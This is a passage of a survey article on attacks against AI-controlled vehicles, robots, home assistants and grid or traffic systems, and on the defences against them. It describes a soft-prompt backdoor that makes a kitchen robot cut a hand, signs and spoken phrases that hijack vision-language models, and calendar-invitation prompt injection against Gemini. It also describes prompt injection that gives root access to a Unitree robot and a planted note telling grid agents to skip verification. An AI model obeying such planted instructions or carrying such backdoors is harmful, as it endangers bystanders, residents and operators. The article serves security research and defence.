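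With the first lidar, if the pedestrian becomes visible again only at 20 metres, a car in that lane travelling at 60 km/h could no longer stop in time. Braking from that speed takes about 20 metres, and the car covers nearly 17 metres more for each second it takes to react. It is harder to tell how much the laser affected the second lidar, because below 40 metres its software found the pedestrian only about half the time even without an attack.

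The team fooled a lidar and its detection software in these high-speed tests, but a person drove the car, so the tests did not show how a self-driving system would respond. To test that, they used a small vehicle that drives itself with Autoware, a widely used open-source driving system. Without an attack, it stopped 7 metres short of an inflatable car. When the laser hid the inflatable car, the vehicle drove into it. Inserting a fake wall made the vehicle stop on a clear road for as long as the attack lasted. Both attacks succeeded at the system level, but the vehicle was travelling at 5 km/h in the collision test and 15 km/h in the other.

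With lidar, too, an attacker has to keep an obstacle hidden over many measurements in a row, whereas a phantom wall may cause hard braking if it appears for only a few. According to *SoK* (2025), a review of sensor attacks, for a vehicle to hit a hidden object, its software must also give lidar more weight than the other sensors when it combines their data. Sato and colleagues note that the most highly automated vehicles depend heavily on lidar, but they concede that robotaxi companies may have their own protections.

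*Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) reports that ordinary flat mirrors can redirect a lidar's beams, creating phantom obstacles or hiding real ones, and that the false data led Autoware to drive dangerously. In *PhantomLiDAR*, Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) investigated using electromagnetic interference instead of light to manipulate the sensor's output. Mirrors matter most for public risk because they require no electronics or special skill.

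### Wrong position, wrong data, wrong destination

A vehicle can also use lidar to work out where it is, by matching each scan against a map or earlier scans. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) describes real-world tests on ground vehicles in which a laser shifted the calculated position by more than 4.2 metres, which is wider than a typical lane. This happened with all three of the common positioning methods tested. Such attacks used to fail often in streets and buildings, where many distinct features help the software locate the vehicle. In *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026), Nagata, Koide and colleagues greatly improved the success rate there by changing the false signals over time.

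A car that misjudges its position may still drive correctly, because it may also follow lane markings or the vehicle ahead. *DisorientLiDAR* (2025), which covers a similar attack, found much the same effect in recorded data, in Autoware and in a physical test. The paper warns manufacturers not to rely on simulation alone. That advice is sensible, but the paper's own results only weakly support it, because the simulation and the physical test agreed.

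Attackers can also send false data to cars that share sensor data with each other. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) simulated an attack that made a vehicle in the next lane appear to be in the victim car's path. The victim car braked on 9 of 12 clear roads, losing an average of 11.7 km/h, about half its speed, within a second. The reverse attack made a stopped vehicle in the car's path appear to be out of the way. In the worst case, the car kept driving at 22 km/h until a tenth of a second before impact. These speeds are low, but in this simulation the driving software reacted to the attack at every step.

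*Beyond Crash* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that diverts a self-driving car to a destination the attacker chooses, rather than making it crash. Another car drives in front of the victim with a screen mounted on its back. A rear camera tracks how the victim responds, and a computer changes the picture to steer it gradually off its route. In simulation, the victim ended up at the attacker's destination on 34 of 39 routes. The physical test used only a DonkeyCar, a small model vehicle.

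The victim car is supposed to obey the traffic rules throughout, so a test that counted only collisions and traffic violations would miss the attack. The attack would harm a passenger taken to the wrong place or the owner of a valuable cargo. But the attacker has to stay in front of the car for the whole journey, so the method is poorly suited to attacking many cars at once.

Newer driving software, which turns camera images directly into a planned path, is also vulnerable. *Off the Rails* (2026) found that printed patterns in the scene affected such planners less than direct changes to the digital image did. The printed patterns lowered one planner's driving score by at most 3.3 per cent. Digital attacks degraded the same planner substantially, so the small effect of the printed patterns probably reflects the difficulty of attacking through a camera rather than the planner's robustness.

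### Defences and their side effects

Storing signs in memory helps a car resist attacks that hide real signs but makes it more vulnerable to attacks that show it fake ones. As Wang and colleagues note, a defence against hidden signs has to work at only one of the moments when the car can store the sign, while a defence against fake signs has to work at all of them.

Ma, Wang and colleagues tested several defences against their posters and found that protection can have serious drawbacks. The three defences in the table search an image for suspicious patches.

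| Defence | Fake signs that still succeed | Genuine signs that the car still recognises |
|---|---:|---:|
| NAPGuard | 83% | 97% |
| SAC | 58% | Not given |
| NutNet | 44% | 4% |

The NutNet defence stops more than half of the attacks but makes the car miss 96 per cent of real signs, so installing it would do more damage than most attackers could. Compressing or blurring the image before the detector processes it helped only partly. Another defence, ContraNet, compares the meaning of an image with the features that the detector uses. It caught only the fakes without text.

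Two features that lidar makers introduced to stop sensors from interfering with each other also help against attacks. Randomly varying the timing of the pulses defeats attacks that must predict where the lidar will measure next. Pulse fingerprinting limited an older removal attack to about 20 per cent of the measured points on two lidars. Sato and colleagues designed a stronger attack that removed at least 96 per cent, though it requires more knowledge of the lidar and better equipment. They suggest that vehicles should detect the distinctive noise such an attack produces and slow down. This would reduce the danger to pedestrians, but it would also let anyone with a suitable laser hold up traffic.

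Checks against a second source of information look more promising. Nagata and colleagues compare the position given by the lidar with data from motion sensors inside the vehicle, which a laser cannot reach. Their defence detected the false positions and reduced the resulting drift. PoseGuard, a defence for shared data, detected the attack in all 22 simulated runs. In both cases the team that designed the attack also designed the defence, so it is not yet clear how well either defence works against an attacker who knows about it. Solanki, Amiri and colleagues (2026) found in *Blinded by the beam* that an attacker aiming a laser at a camera no longer has to keep adjusting the beam, and they propose a defence against such attacks.

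Practitioners seem to prefer this kind of cross-checking. *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (2025), a survey of industry and academia, reports how commonly they use different defences against sensor attacks. The figure was about 85 per cent for both combining several sensors and looking for abnormal data, 30 per cent for training models on attack examples, and 18.5 per cent for physical shields. But only 27 per cent of the participants said that they tested sensors at all.

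### From a successful test to a crash

In the tests on physical vehicles, the projected images in the empty car park and the two lidar attacks on the Autoware vehicle most clearly affected the driving system as a whole. They showed that an attacker can make a vehicle leave its lane, hit an obstacle or stop when nothing is in its way. However, the collision happened at walking pace. A car at 60 km/h has 144 times as much kinetic energy as the same car at 5 km/h, so a collision that bruises someone at the lower speed could kill them at the higher one.

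Sato and colleagues consider it very likely that their crash could also happen at high speed, since their laser worked at 60 km/h in a separate test. This is plausible for a vehicle with similar software and no other sensor that can overrule the lidar. But nobody has yet shown the laser causing a crash at that speed in a single test. A faster vehicle might use different sensors, start braking earlier or hand control to a person, and any of these could prevent the crash.

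*Will it stop?* (2026) describes braking trials in which cars on sale approach a stationary dummy vehicle at various speeds. In some trials, a car in front changes lanes and reveals the dummy. A run succeeds only if the car stops before the dummy without the safety driver's help. Researchers could run the same trials with and without an attack and compare how often the car fails to stop. None of the attack studies described here did this with a car on sale, so their dashboard results cannot give a crash rate. Their simulations cannot give one either, because they depend on how well the simulated sensors and brakes match real ones.

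Better braking tests would still not show how many people would try such an attack or manage to set it up, because every experiment starts with the attack in place. The poster already hangs beside the road, or the laser already points at the car. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) goes further and assumes that the intruder is already inside the vehicle's network. This is a reasonable way to study damage, but only records of attacks on vehicles in service can help show how common attacks would be. Manufacturers can use the experiments to identify which weaknesses to repair, but the 97 per cent for fake signs and the 6.67 per cent for hidden ones are not estimates of how many people would be hurt.

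## Experiments on robots and household devices

Many newer robots act on speech and text as well as images, because a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, plans their work. This gives attackers new ways to use words to cause harmful movements.

### From a spoken request to a movement

A language model lets people direct a robot by talking to it. In *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers*, DeGeurin (2026) gives the example of asking a robot to bring an apple to the cutting board and cut it with a knife. The model turns this request into a task plan of six short steps, from finding the apple to cutting it.

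Each step of the plan consists of an action the robot can already perform and the object to perform it on. If the step is to grab a knife, for example, a vision program locates the knife in the camera image, and a controller calculates how each joint of the arm has to turn and drives the motors. The controller may keep the arm from hitting the table, but it usually doesn't check whether the plan makes sense. Without such a check, the robot carries out a step to cut a hand as it would with any other object.

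An attacker can tamper with a robot's AI model during training, plant an instruction in what the robot hears or sees, or break into the software between the model and the motors. Several teams have also jailbroken robots by wording requests so that the model ignored its safety rules.

### A backdoor in a kitchen robot

Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues at Binghamton University planted a backdoor in a robot's planner (*MuTRAP*, 2025). They presented the work at IROS 2026, a large robotics conference.

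Robot makers often use a general language model on a central server and adapt it to a particular job with a soft prompt, a small set of trained numbers that accompanies each request. The attack poisons only the soft prompt. The attacker has to supply its training data or have access to the training itself, and later has to get a trigger word into a request to the robot.

The researchers trained the planners on 5,000 examples of household tasks and tested seven openly available models, each with two triggers. The models scored between 97.3 and 100 per cent for producing the harmful plan when the request contained a trigger, and at least 99.4 per cent for avoiding harmful steps when it did not.

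The first score gives partial credit. The harmful plan has three steps: find a knife, grab it and cut a hand. A plan with only the first two earns two thirds of a point, although it hurts nobody. But even if every incomplete plan lacked only the cut, a score of 97.3 per cent would mean that 8.1 per cent of plans (3 × 2.7) were incomplete and about 92 per cent contained all three steps.

A backdoor is useful to an attacker only if nobody discovers it first. When the team gave one model ten triggers chosen by older methods, other unfamiliar words in the same position also set off the harmful plan 71.6 per cent of the time, which an owner might notice during testing. The team's own method, which calculates suitable triggers, reduced the figure to 2.5 per cent. It also let the attacker link different triggers to different plans. In a test, one trigger led to the cut hand and another to a cat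 on a hot stove, each with a score of 99.1 per cent.

Performance on ordinary chores would not have exposed the backdoor either. In a household simulator, five planners without the backdoor averaged success rates of 37 to 69 per cent across six simple tasks. With the backdoor, the same five averaged 45 to 71 per cent. Success rates on individual tasks changed sharply, but in no consistent direction. The planners often failed at these tasks with or without the backdoor.

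In the physical demonstration, the team placed toy fruit, a toy knife and a toy hand on a table in front of a robot arm on a wheeled base. The researchers asked the robot to serve an apple and added a trigger. The robot put the apple on the board, picked up the knife and cut the hand. The attack succeeded at the system level, but the team gives no success rate for the physical robot. The toy hand lay still, whereas a person might pull away.

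The tested models were small, with no more than about 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and the team could not include closed commercial models. Newer models won't necessarily resist the attack, because the attacker trains the harmful behaviour into the soft prompt. Two models built for step-by-step reasoning scored only about two points lower than the others. The attacker's main obstacle is probably getting access to the training.

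### A second model that checks the plan

In *PROTEA*, the same group (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026) proposed a defence in which a second language model judges the plan and can stop the robot. In the simplest version, the judge sees the whole plan and a description of everything in the room. A second version leaves out objects that the plan doesn't use. The full PROTEA method also checks the plan one step at a time and records how each step changes the room.

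Such a record is useful because steps that are harmless on their own can add up to a harmful plan. A robot might pour bleach into a cup, move the cup to a table and later serve coffee in it, with unrelated chores in between. The team started with 750 harmless household plans and inserted 91 kinds of dangerous behaviour to make harmful versions. In the hardest cases, at least five harmless steps separated the harmful ones.

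The table shows results for three of the six judges. Recall is the share of harmful plans that the judge flagged, and precision is the share of flagged plans that were harmful.

| Judge | Recall, whole plan | Precision, whole plan | Recall, step by step | Precision, step by step |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o-mini | 94.0% | 90.2% | 92.4% | 80.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85.5% | 96.3% | 85.6% | 75.4% |
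| Grok-3-mini | 95.5% | 92.9% | 94.6% | 68.9% |

Checking each step separately made these judges worse. They flagged actions that looked suspicious only in isolation, such as walking towards a bin, and wasteful ones, such as throwing away clean towels. The method helped three other models that had missed many harmful plans. When these models assessed whole plans, Llama 3.3 caught 79 per cent of the harmful ones, Mixtral 53 per cent and Phi-4 51 per cent. A robot maker therefore has to test each combination of judge and method.

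The precision figures understate how often false alarms would interrupt a robot at home, where harmful plans are rare. If the test had equal numbers of harmful and harmless plans, Grok-3-mini stopped about 7 in 100 harmless plans when it saw the whole plan and about 43 in 100 when it checked each step. If a robot did, say, 50 chores a day, it would stop needlessly three or four times a day with the first method and 21 times with the second, and many owners would probably switch the judge off.

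The judges had the most trouble with plans that lost people's belongings, for example by putting keys or a phone in the bin. In a demonstration on a real robot, a harmful plan made it throw away a medicine container, which could be more dangerous than breaking a mirror. The test's six categories of harm do not include direct injuries like the cut hand, and the researchers did not test the defence on plans from their own backdoor. A plan to cut a hand should be easier to recognise than one to throw away a medicine container, but the method assumes that the attacker has not tampered with the judge.

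### Signs that give orders

Attackers can also mislead a robot with a sign placed where its camera will see it, which, unlike a backdoor, requires no access to the model's training. Burbano and colleagues, who described the hypothetical police drone, tested such signs on three tasks. A drone had to choose a safe roof for an emergency landing or find a particular police car, and a driving system had to choose a manoeuvre, for example at a crossing with pedestrians. UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text can hijack AI enabled robots* (2026), a summary from the team's own university, describes the work as the first academic study of this kind of attack.

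The team used one language model to suggest short phrases and tried them on the attacked model. A second program then searched for the best combination of phrase and colours. The table shows how often the attacked model made the decision the attacker wanted, on images the team had not used to design the signs.

| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
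|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Emergency landing | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Driving | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Finding a car | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |

InternVL, a smaller open model, often made the wrong decision even when there was no sign, so adding one raised its rate of wrong decisions by only 18 percentage points in the driving task. The effect on GPT-4o, a commercial model from OpenAI, was much larger, which Burbano and colleagues attribute to its better reading ability. If they are right, improving how well models read can make robots easier to attack, unless developers also teach the models which text to ignore.

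A simple handwritten order often fails. In one test, the driving system detected a sign telling it to go but stopped for pedestrians. It drove on only after the researchers changed the sign's colours. Wording had a larger effect than colour overall. In the landing task, signs with poorly chosen words misled GPT-4o 6 per cent of the time, whatever their colours. Better words raised this to 26 per cent in plain colours and 73 per cent in the best colours. An attacker therefore needs many trial runs on the same model and must know the robot's task and standing instructions.

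The researchers also tested printed signs with a small robotic vehicle whose way was blocked by another vehicle. GPT-4o wrongly chose to continue in 4 per cent of cases without a sign, 88 per cent with a sign on the obstacle and 93 per cent with a sign beside the route. These rates count the model's decisions on photographs from the vehicle's camera, not collisions. GPT-4o's written reasoning mentioned that moving forward could cause a crash but cited the sign as evidence that it was safe.

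The best evidence that an attack can succeed against a whole system comes from a flight simulator. The drone always landed on the clear roof when there was no sign, but when a sign gave it a false order, it landed on a roof covered in debris in 92 per cent of runs, even though its height, its viewing angle and the light kept changing. Such an order may need to work only once, when the drone chooses where to land.

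Filtering out all text would stop these attacks, but a driverless car has to obey a road worker who holds up a sign. Accepting orders only from known people might work in a home but not on a public street. Burbano and colleagues conclude that the robot would have to judge whether an order is appropriate in its situation. In their experiments, GPT-4o could not do this reliably even when it had recognised the danger.

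GPT-4o also followed orders on signs written in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English, so an attacker could choose a language that few passers-by understand.

### Robots without a written plan

Some newer robots use a vision-language-action model, which turns a camera image and an instruction directly into movements without first writing a plan. A judge like PROTEA cannot check these robots, because there is no list of steps for it to read.

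Attackers can mislead such models with extra text in the instruction or a patterned patch in the camera's view. Al Nahian and colleagues note that these additions often work for only one input, so the attacker has to calculate new ones when the request changes. Only one of the three studies of this type in their comparison used a real robot. *ANNIE* showed that such attacks work far better when the attacker has full access to the model.

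An attacker also needs to know which type of model a robot uses. According to Burbano and colleagues, patches designed to change a steering angle directly are hard to use on a machine that first writes its decision in words.

When there is no plan to check, the robot's controller has to catch dangerous movements itself. Limits on speed and force can make an injury less severe, whatever caused the movement. A rule that keeps a robot holding a knife away from people would also have prevented the cut hand, if the robot could reliably detect people and the attacker could not switch the rule off.

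### Unitree's robot dogs and humanoids

Several teams' tests of robots from the Chinese company Unitree show how attacks on a model differ from attacks on the software around it. At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, a group called BT6 made a Unitree Go2 robot dog behave aggressively. According to the Russian-language news report *Взлом? Не, просто поговорили — и робопес Unitree напал на человека* (Antipov, 2026), the group used only the robot's built-in camera and microphone, and did not steal passwords or change the robot's firmware (its permanent software).

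The dog's decisions came from two versions of Gemini Robotics-ER, a Google model for robots. In one experiment, phrases spoken nearby became part of the model's input, and the robot then behaved more aggressively. In another, a QR code contained an instruction to run up to a person wearing certain clothes and jump. BT6 compared the robot's behaviour before, during and after the spoken attack, but Antipov gives no success rates. The demonstration is still important because the models are newer than those in the sign experiments and the attack affected a real machine.

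BT6 also warned that an attacker's words can make the robot ignore, delay or misinterpret its operator's later commands. If one of those commands is an order to stop, bystanders lose a safeguard that most people would assume they have.

The group found separate flaws in the Go2's firmware. An attacker could, for example, interfere with wireless updates or run programs on the robot over Wi-Fi or Bluetooth. One flaw could affect the part of the memory the robot uses for a factory reset, so a reset might not remove an intruder. An attacker doesn't need to deceive the AI to use these flaws. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) had already studied the whole Go2 system in *Beyond Model Jailbreak* and argued that jailbreaks were drawing attention away from such weaknesses.

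The UniBLEed disclosure concerns only the surrounding software. In August 2026, the security researcher Olivier Laflamme showed how someone within Bluetooth range could take full control of a Unitree G1 humanoid robot. The robot costs about $20,000, according to Novel Bits' *A "wormable" Bluetooth attack on humanoid robots* (2026). An advisory from the security company VulnCheck, *Unitree G1 EDU 1.5.2 BLE GATT RCE via WiFi Provisioning Stack*, states that the attacker needs neither a password nor a paired device. It rates the flaw's severity at 7.7 out of 10 but classifies the attack as complex.

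Laflamme's title refers to any G1 within range, but VulnCheck lists only the EDU version with firmware up to 1.5.2. The Bluetooth attack can reach the computer that controls the robot's walking, according to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026). Laflamme also found a second route to full control, over a network. Unitree repaired a related check in its cloud service in July, but at the end of August no firmware version was confirmed to fix either flaw. An attacker who controls the robot's walking could endanger people nearby, though none of these accounts mentions an injury.

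IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* describes UniPwn, a Bluetooth flaw that Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed in September 2025. It affected two models of Unitree robot dog and two humanoids, which share firmware according to the US vulnerability database entry, NVD's *CVE-2025-35027*. The researchers warned that one infected robot could search for others within Bluetooth range and take them over without human help. Robots in the same room would then be more likely to fail together than independently.

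Attackers can also use a robot's AI model to take control of its software. In their talk *Skynet Starter Kit*, Qu, Xu and Xiao used prompt injection on the AI agent of a Unitree robot, the G1, to gain full control of its operating system. According to *39C3*, heise's report on the talk, the G1 used ChatGPT's language model to interpret voice commands, and carefully chosen sentences made it run system commands. They also found that a weakness in Unitree's cloud service let them take over any G1 connected to the internet.

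| Finding | Attack on the model | Attack on surrounding software | Where the attacker can be |
|---|---|---|---|
| BT6, robot dog | Yes | Yes, through separate flaws | Near the robot, for the attack on the model |
| UniBLEed, humanoid | No | Yes | Within Bluetooth range or on a nearby network |
| UniPwn, dogs and humanoids | No | Yes | Within Bluetooth range of one robot |
| Qu and colleagues, humanoid | Yes | Yes, partly through the model | Near the robot or, for the cloud flaw, anywhere online |

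UniBLEed and UniPwn would have been possible even with a better language model, and the Go2's model would still follow a stranger's instructions after a firmware update. Some repairs are also slow. When Qu's team took remote control of a G1 without its pairing password, Unitree replied that only the next generation of hardware could fix the flaw, according to heise.

### Calendar invitations that open windows

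AI assistants can control a home's heating, lights and windows, so an attacker can cause physical effects there without a robot. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) attacked assistants that run on Google's Gemini model by sending a calendar invitation or an email with instructions hidden in ordinary text. When the user later asked about upcoming events or new messages, the assistant read the text and followed the instructions.

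The researchers made the assistant open the windows and switch on the boiler in an apartment. They demonstrated 14 attacks in all, some of which deleted appointments or streamed video of the user. The attack requires the victim's email address but no special equipment or knowledge of the model's inner workings. The resident suffers third-party harm because Google operates the assistant, and a flatmate or guest who has never used it might too.

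The team rated 73 per cent of the threats as high to critical. They classed an open window as severe, because a burglar could climb in, and an activated boiler as moderate. They estimated likelihood from the equipment, skill, knowledge, time and user involvement that each attack requires, so the rating reflects how easy the attacks are, not how often anyone tries them. The researchers ran every test on their own accounts.

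They reported the attacks to Google in February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to prepare its defences. By June it had added three kinds of protection:

- The assistant asks the user to confirm more sensitive actions.
- It handles web links more strictly.
- Additional classifiers, which are models that sort text into categories, look for hidden instructions.

In its statement, Google called the attacks theoretical, although Nassi and colleagues had filmed them working on Google's products. With defences in place, the researchers lowered their risk ratings to between very low and medium. Google says it tested its changes extensively in-house, but outside tests would be better evidence, especially tests with attackers who know about the new filters.

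Because the assistant runs on Google's servers, Google could protect all users without waiting for them to install anything. Owners of other household machines may have to install updates themselves. *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (Modern Robotics & A.I., 2026) reports flaws that let strangers control other people's robot vacuum cleaners, but considers the practical risk to most British households small for now. It recommends regular updates and a separate Wi-Fi network for such devices.

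Asking users to confirm commands works better for a smart window than for a kitchen robot. A resident can easily approve or refuse one unexpected command to open a window. But a user who has to approve every step of slicing an apple will soon stop reading the requests, and a single approval for the whole task would not reveal that the robot's target had changed from the apple to a person's hand.

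## Simulations of power grids, water, traffic and hospitals

An attack on the electricity supply could affect a whole city. Researchers can't test such attacks on a live grid because no utility would let them cut off its customers, so they use simulators, often with published test networks that stand in for a real grid. A simulation can follow an attack from a false input to a household without power, but its result depends on what the researchers assume about the attacker, the equipment and the people in the control room.

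AI's role in these services ranges from forecasting to direct control. The *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (2026) lists real-time grid control, advice to operators, predictive maintenance and compliance monitoring as uses of AI in energy systems. Often the AI only makes a forecast, and conventional software or a person decides what to do with it. A machine-learned traffic controller, by contrast, chooses which signal turns green. Language models are also moving from giving advice to taking action. *TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) compares five language-model systems for power grids. Four can carry out actions, and three of those have no explicit check on the physical consequences.

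### How a false temperature can cut off customers

Electricity supply has to match demand at every moment, and many power stations need hours to start. Grid operators therefore use a demand forecast to decide a day ahead which stations will run. Temperature is an important input to the forecast because it affects heating and cooling. An attacker who falsifies the temperature data can make the forecast too low, so that too few stations are running to meet demand.

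Chen, Tan and colleagues simulated this chain in *Vulnerabilities of Power System Operations to Load Forecasting Data Injection Attacks* (2019). They trained a forecasting model on Swiss electricity demand, which usually lay between 6,500 and 9,500 megawatts (MW), and on weather forecasts for the main cities. The model's average error was 1.58 per cent. The attacker could alter the temperature data and send the model test queries, but did not know its parameters. This access is plausible because forecasters often get weather data from outside companies.

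Changing the temperatures by no more than 1°F (0.6°C) moved the demand forecast by over 500 MW at some hours. Changes of up to 5°F (2.8°C) pushed the error above 1,200 MW, although the temperature curve still looked much like the original.

The team then used the forecasts to schedule power stations in a test network with 14 nodes. The stations could produce more than one and a half times the peak demand, and the operator scheduled a reserve of 3 per cent above the forecast. With unaltered forecasts, nobody lost power on any of the 122 simulated days. In the strongest attack, the attacker knew the network's layout and could change the temperature data by up to 5°F, which forced the operator to disconnect customers on more than 100 days. Falsifying the forecast for a single node forced disconnections on more than 40 days.

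According to the same group's earlier paper, *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks* (2019), a forecast that is too high mainly wastes money on unnecessary generation, while one that underestimates peak demand can leave customers without power.

The following calculation uses the study's reserve and forecast errors with an invented demand of 9,000 MW. It assumes that the operator schedules generation equal to exactly the forecast plus 3 per cent and can't start more generators in time.

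| Forecast error | Forecast (MW) | Scheduled, with reserve (MW) | Shortfall (MW) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary error, 1.58% too low | 8,858 | 9,124 | 0 |
| Attack, 500 MW too low | 8,500 | 8,755 | 245 |
| Attack, 1,200 MW too low | 7,800 | 8,034 | 966 |

The reserve covers the model's ordinary errors but runs out once the forecast is about 262 MW too low. In the last row, the operator has to disconnect almost 11 per cent of demand. If only homes were disconnected and each was using 1 kilowatt (also an invented figure), nearly a million households would lose power.

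The assumption that nothing else can start in time has a large effect on the result, since an extra 1,000 MW would prevent every disconnection in the example. The study makes the same assumption, because its operator could use only the stations scheduled the day before. A real operator would see demand rising above the forecast and could start fast hydroelectric plants or buy power from neighbouring countries. The study also included no detector for false weather data, although Chen, Tan and colleagues recommend one. Their result of more than 100 days shows how heavily the schedule depended on the forecast, but it doesn't show how often Swiss households would lose power.

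A waterworks that schedules its pumps by forecast demand might have more time to notice the error because it can store water in tanks, but none of the simulations described here tested that.

### Overloaded lines and the start of a cascade

A shortage of generation can also overload power lines. Chen, Tan and colleagues simulated one day on a larger network with 118 nodes. The attacker again knew the network's layout and falsified the forecasts for five or ten nodes. The resulting schedule switched off several generators, some lines exceeded their limits, and customers lost power.

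The 118-node simulation shows how an attack could start a cascade, but the researchers did not simulate what the overloaded lines would do next, so any further failures are an assumption. In a real grid, protective equipment may disconnect an overloaded line, and the remaining lines then have to carry its power. Suppose, with invented figures, that three identical lines share 240 MW equally and each can carry 100 MW. If one fails, the other two have to carry 120 MW each and may fail as well. If the three lines had started with 180 MW, the remaining two would carry 90 MW each, and the failures would stop.

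A grid has less spare power while it recovers from a blackout. *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* (Chao, Ma and Zhang, 2025) simulated a 123-node network that faults had split into four microgrids, each with its own generators. Engineers had to restore power in up to four stages. The attacker could send test queries to the demand forecasting model but did not know its parameters, and falsified the weather data used to forecast demand at seven nodes. The table gives the smallest number of altered weather entries that made the recovery fail.

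| Microgrid | Altered weather entries | Demand left without power |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | No failure | 0% |
| 2 | 6 | 21.6% |
| 3 | 8 | 1.2% |
| 4 | 4 | 81.0% |

The fourth microgrid failed at the second stage. In one run, its customers needed 2,844 kilowatts, only 22 more than planned, but its flexible generators could not increase output quickly enough. The simulation counts a stage as failed if no solution keeps the grid within all its limits. Engineers on site might leave a few customers disconnected a little longer and carry on, so the 81 per cent figure may well be too pessimistic.

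The limits also failed at nodes the attacker had not touched, so the simulation did measure some spread within a microgrid. But the first microgrid recovered fully despite an attack on one of its nodes, probably because it had enough spare generation. Chao and colleagues recommend keeping flexible generators in reserve for the later stages of a recovery.

### A backdoor in the forecasting model

An attacker who can poison a model's training data can create a new weakness instead of relying on the model's ordinary ones. *Mind the Intention* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) planted a backdoor in models that forecast solar power and other local energy resources. The attacker could tamper with the training data and later add a trigger to the model's input, but did not know the model's inner workings. Without the trigger, the model was almost as accurate as a clean one. Two programs that search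 for abnormal data were barely better than chance at detecting the attack.

The most complex test also scheduled batteries and electric car charging. With a clean model, imperfect forecasts made the result, measured mainly by cost, 3.1 per cent worse than the best possible one. The backdoor raised that figure to an average of 27.8 per cent across four test networks.

In one case, the attacked model predicted too much solar power, so the batteries stored too little energy and the network had to buy electricity when it was most expensive. If the grid could reduce car charging at any time, the attack raised costs and interrupted charging. Without that safeguard, the scheduling software found no plan that kept the network within its limits. The simulation did not include the outage that might follow.

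Other defences search the grid's records for signs of an attack. *Detect, Repair and Audit* (2026) describes a test on more than 30 days of simulated grid data, with attacks that altered commands or measurements or cut off communications. A language model that read the records in a single pass found 13 of the 18 periods containing an attack. It also raised 16 false alarms in 180 normal periods, so more than half of its alarms were false.

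### Traffic lights that respond to fake cars

A learned controller's output takes effect directly, without a separate program or person deciding what to do with it. In *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control*, Saleh, Lazos and Abdel-Rahman (2026) simulated a real junction in Cologne run by such a controller. Every ten seconds, the controller chooses which directions get a green light, using queue lengths that vehicles report by radio.

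The attacker controlled the reports from one of the four approach roads and could add fake cars to its queue. The attacker could see the signals, but not the traffic on the other roads or the controller's model. Adding the fake cars requires either one compromised device that reports for the whole road or many false vehicle identities, since the researchers do not claim that a single real car could report itself as 20.

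| Situation | Average wait, all vehicles |
|---|---:|
| Learned controller, no attack | 5.3 s |
| Ten fake cars per lane | 15.4 s |
| Twenty fake cars per lane | 27.2 s |
| Fixed timetable, no attack | 38.9 s |

Other road users bore almost all of the delay. With ten fake cars per lane, the average wait fell from 2.2 to 1.7 seconds on the attacker's road and rose from 3.2 to 14.8 seconds on the other three. A simpler attack, which always reported the maximum number of fake cars, caused average waits of 17.5 and 28.4 seconds, slightly more than the attacks that used a model to imitate the controller.

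The controller could choose only combinations of green lights that keep conflicting streams of traffic apart, so the attack caused delays but did not give crossing cars a green light at the same time. Saleh and colleagues report average waits, which do not show how much time an ambulance in one of the queues would lose.

Switching to simpler equipment after an attack could make delays worse. The last row of the table shows that drivers at this junction would wait longer under the fixed timetable than under any attack the researchers considered realistic, though a better timetable might reduce the difference. The researchers suggest checking whether a queue could physically have grown as fast as reported, but they tested no defences. They simulated only one junction, so it is unclear whether the queues would block the next one.

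### Language models in the control room

Some grid designs put a conventional program between a language model and the equipment to calculate the effect of each proposed action and block unsafe ones. In Rafy's simulation, such a check stopped all 421 unsafe proposals made under attack. But Rafy used the same description of the grid both for the check and to decide which proposals were unsafe. When the power lines could carry 20 per cent less than the program assumed, it approved 30 per cent of unsafe actions. The proposals came from a random generator set to choose an unsafe action 84 per cent of the time, so the experiment did not measure how easily an attacker can mislead a language model.

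*Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) tested three of Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models on a simulated local power grid. Each model had to decide whether the grid's solar plants could supply more power without raising the voltage above its limit. An attacker controlled all the data from the solar plants and knew the operator's model of the grid, but could not alter readings from customers' electricity meters.

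A conventional check that relied on the false data approved 95 per cent of unsafe requests. None of the language models' decisions on 174 unsafe requests caused a violation, because the models usually compared the data with customers' meters, although their instructions did not require it. When the attacker also planted a note saying that verification was unnecessary, the models approved 3 of 87 unsafe requests. The smallest model approved two of these and the largest approved none.

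The models were cautious and allowed only 68 to 76 per cent of the extra power that would have been safe. Xia also designed a conventional check that uses customers' meters directly. It approved 3.1 per cent of unsafe requests, but it rejected 22 per cent of safe ones, all of them close to the voltage limit. When an attacker prepared specifically for this check, it approved 20 per cent of unsafe requests. The simulation modelled voltage but not whether equipment would fail or customers would lose power.

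*SiLR* (2026) reports an even better result for a grid agent with a program that checks its actions. No attack succeeded in 60 episodes, some of which used prompt injection or false observations. With so few episodes, the true success rate could still be as high as about 6 per cent.

Attackers who could send a series of messages had more success in a simulated nuclear control room. In *NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026), five copies of a language model ran the plant as a team. The attacker could pose as an outside authority, a colleague or a supplier, or speak through a compromised assistant, but had no direct access to the controls. Each session allowed up to ten messages, and the attack succeeded if the plant lost one of six critical safety functions.

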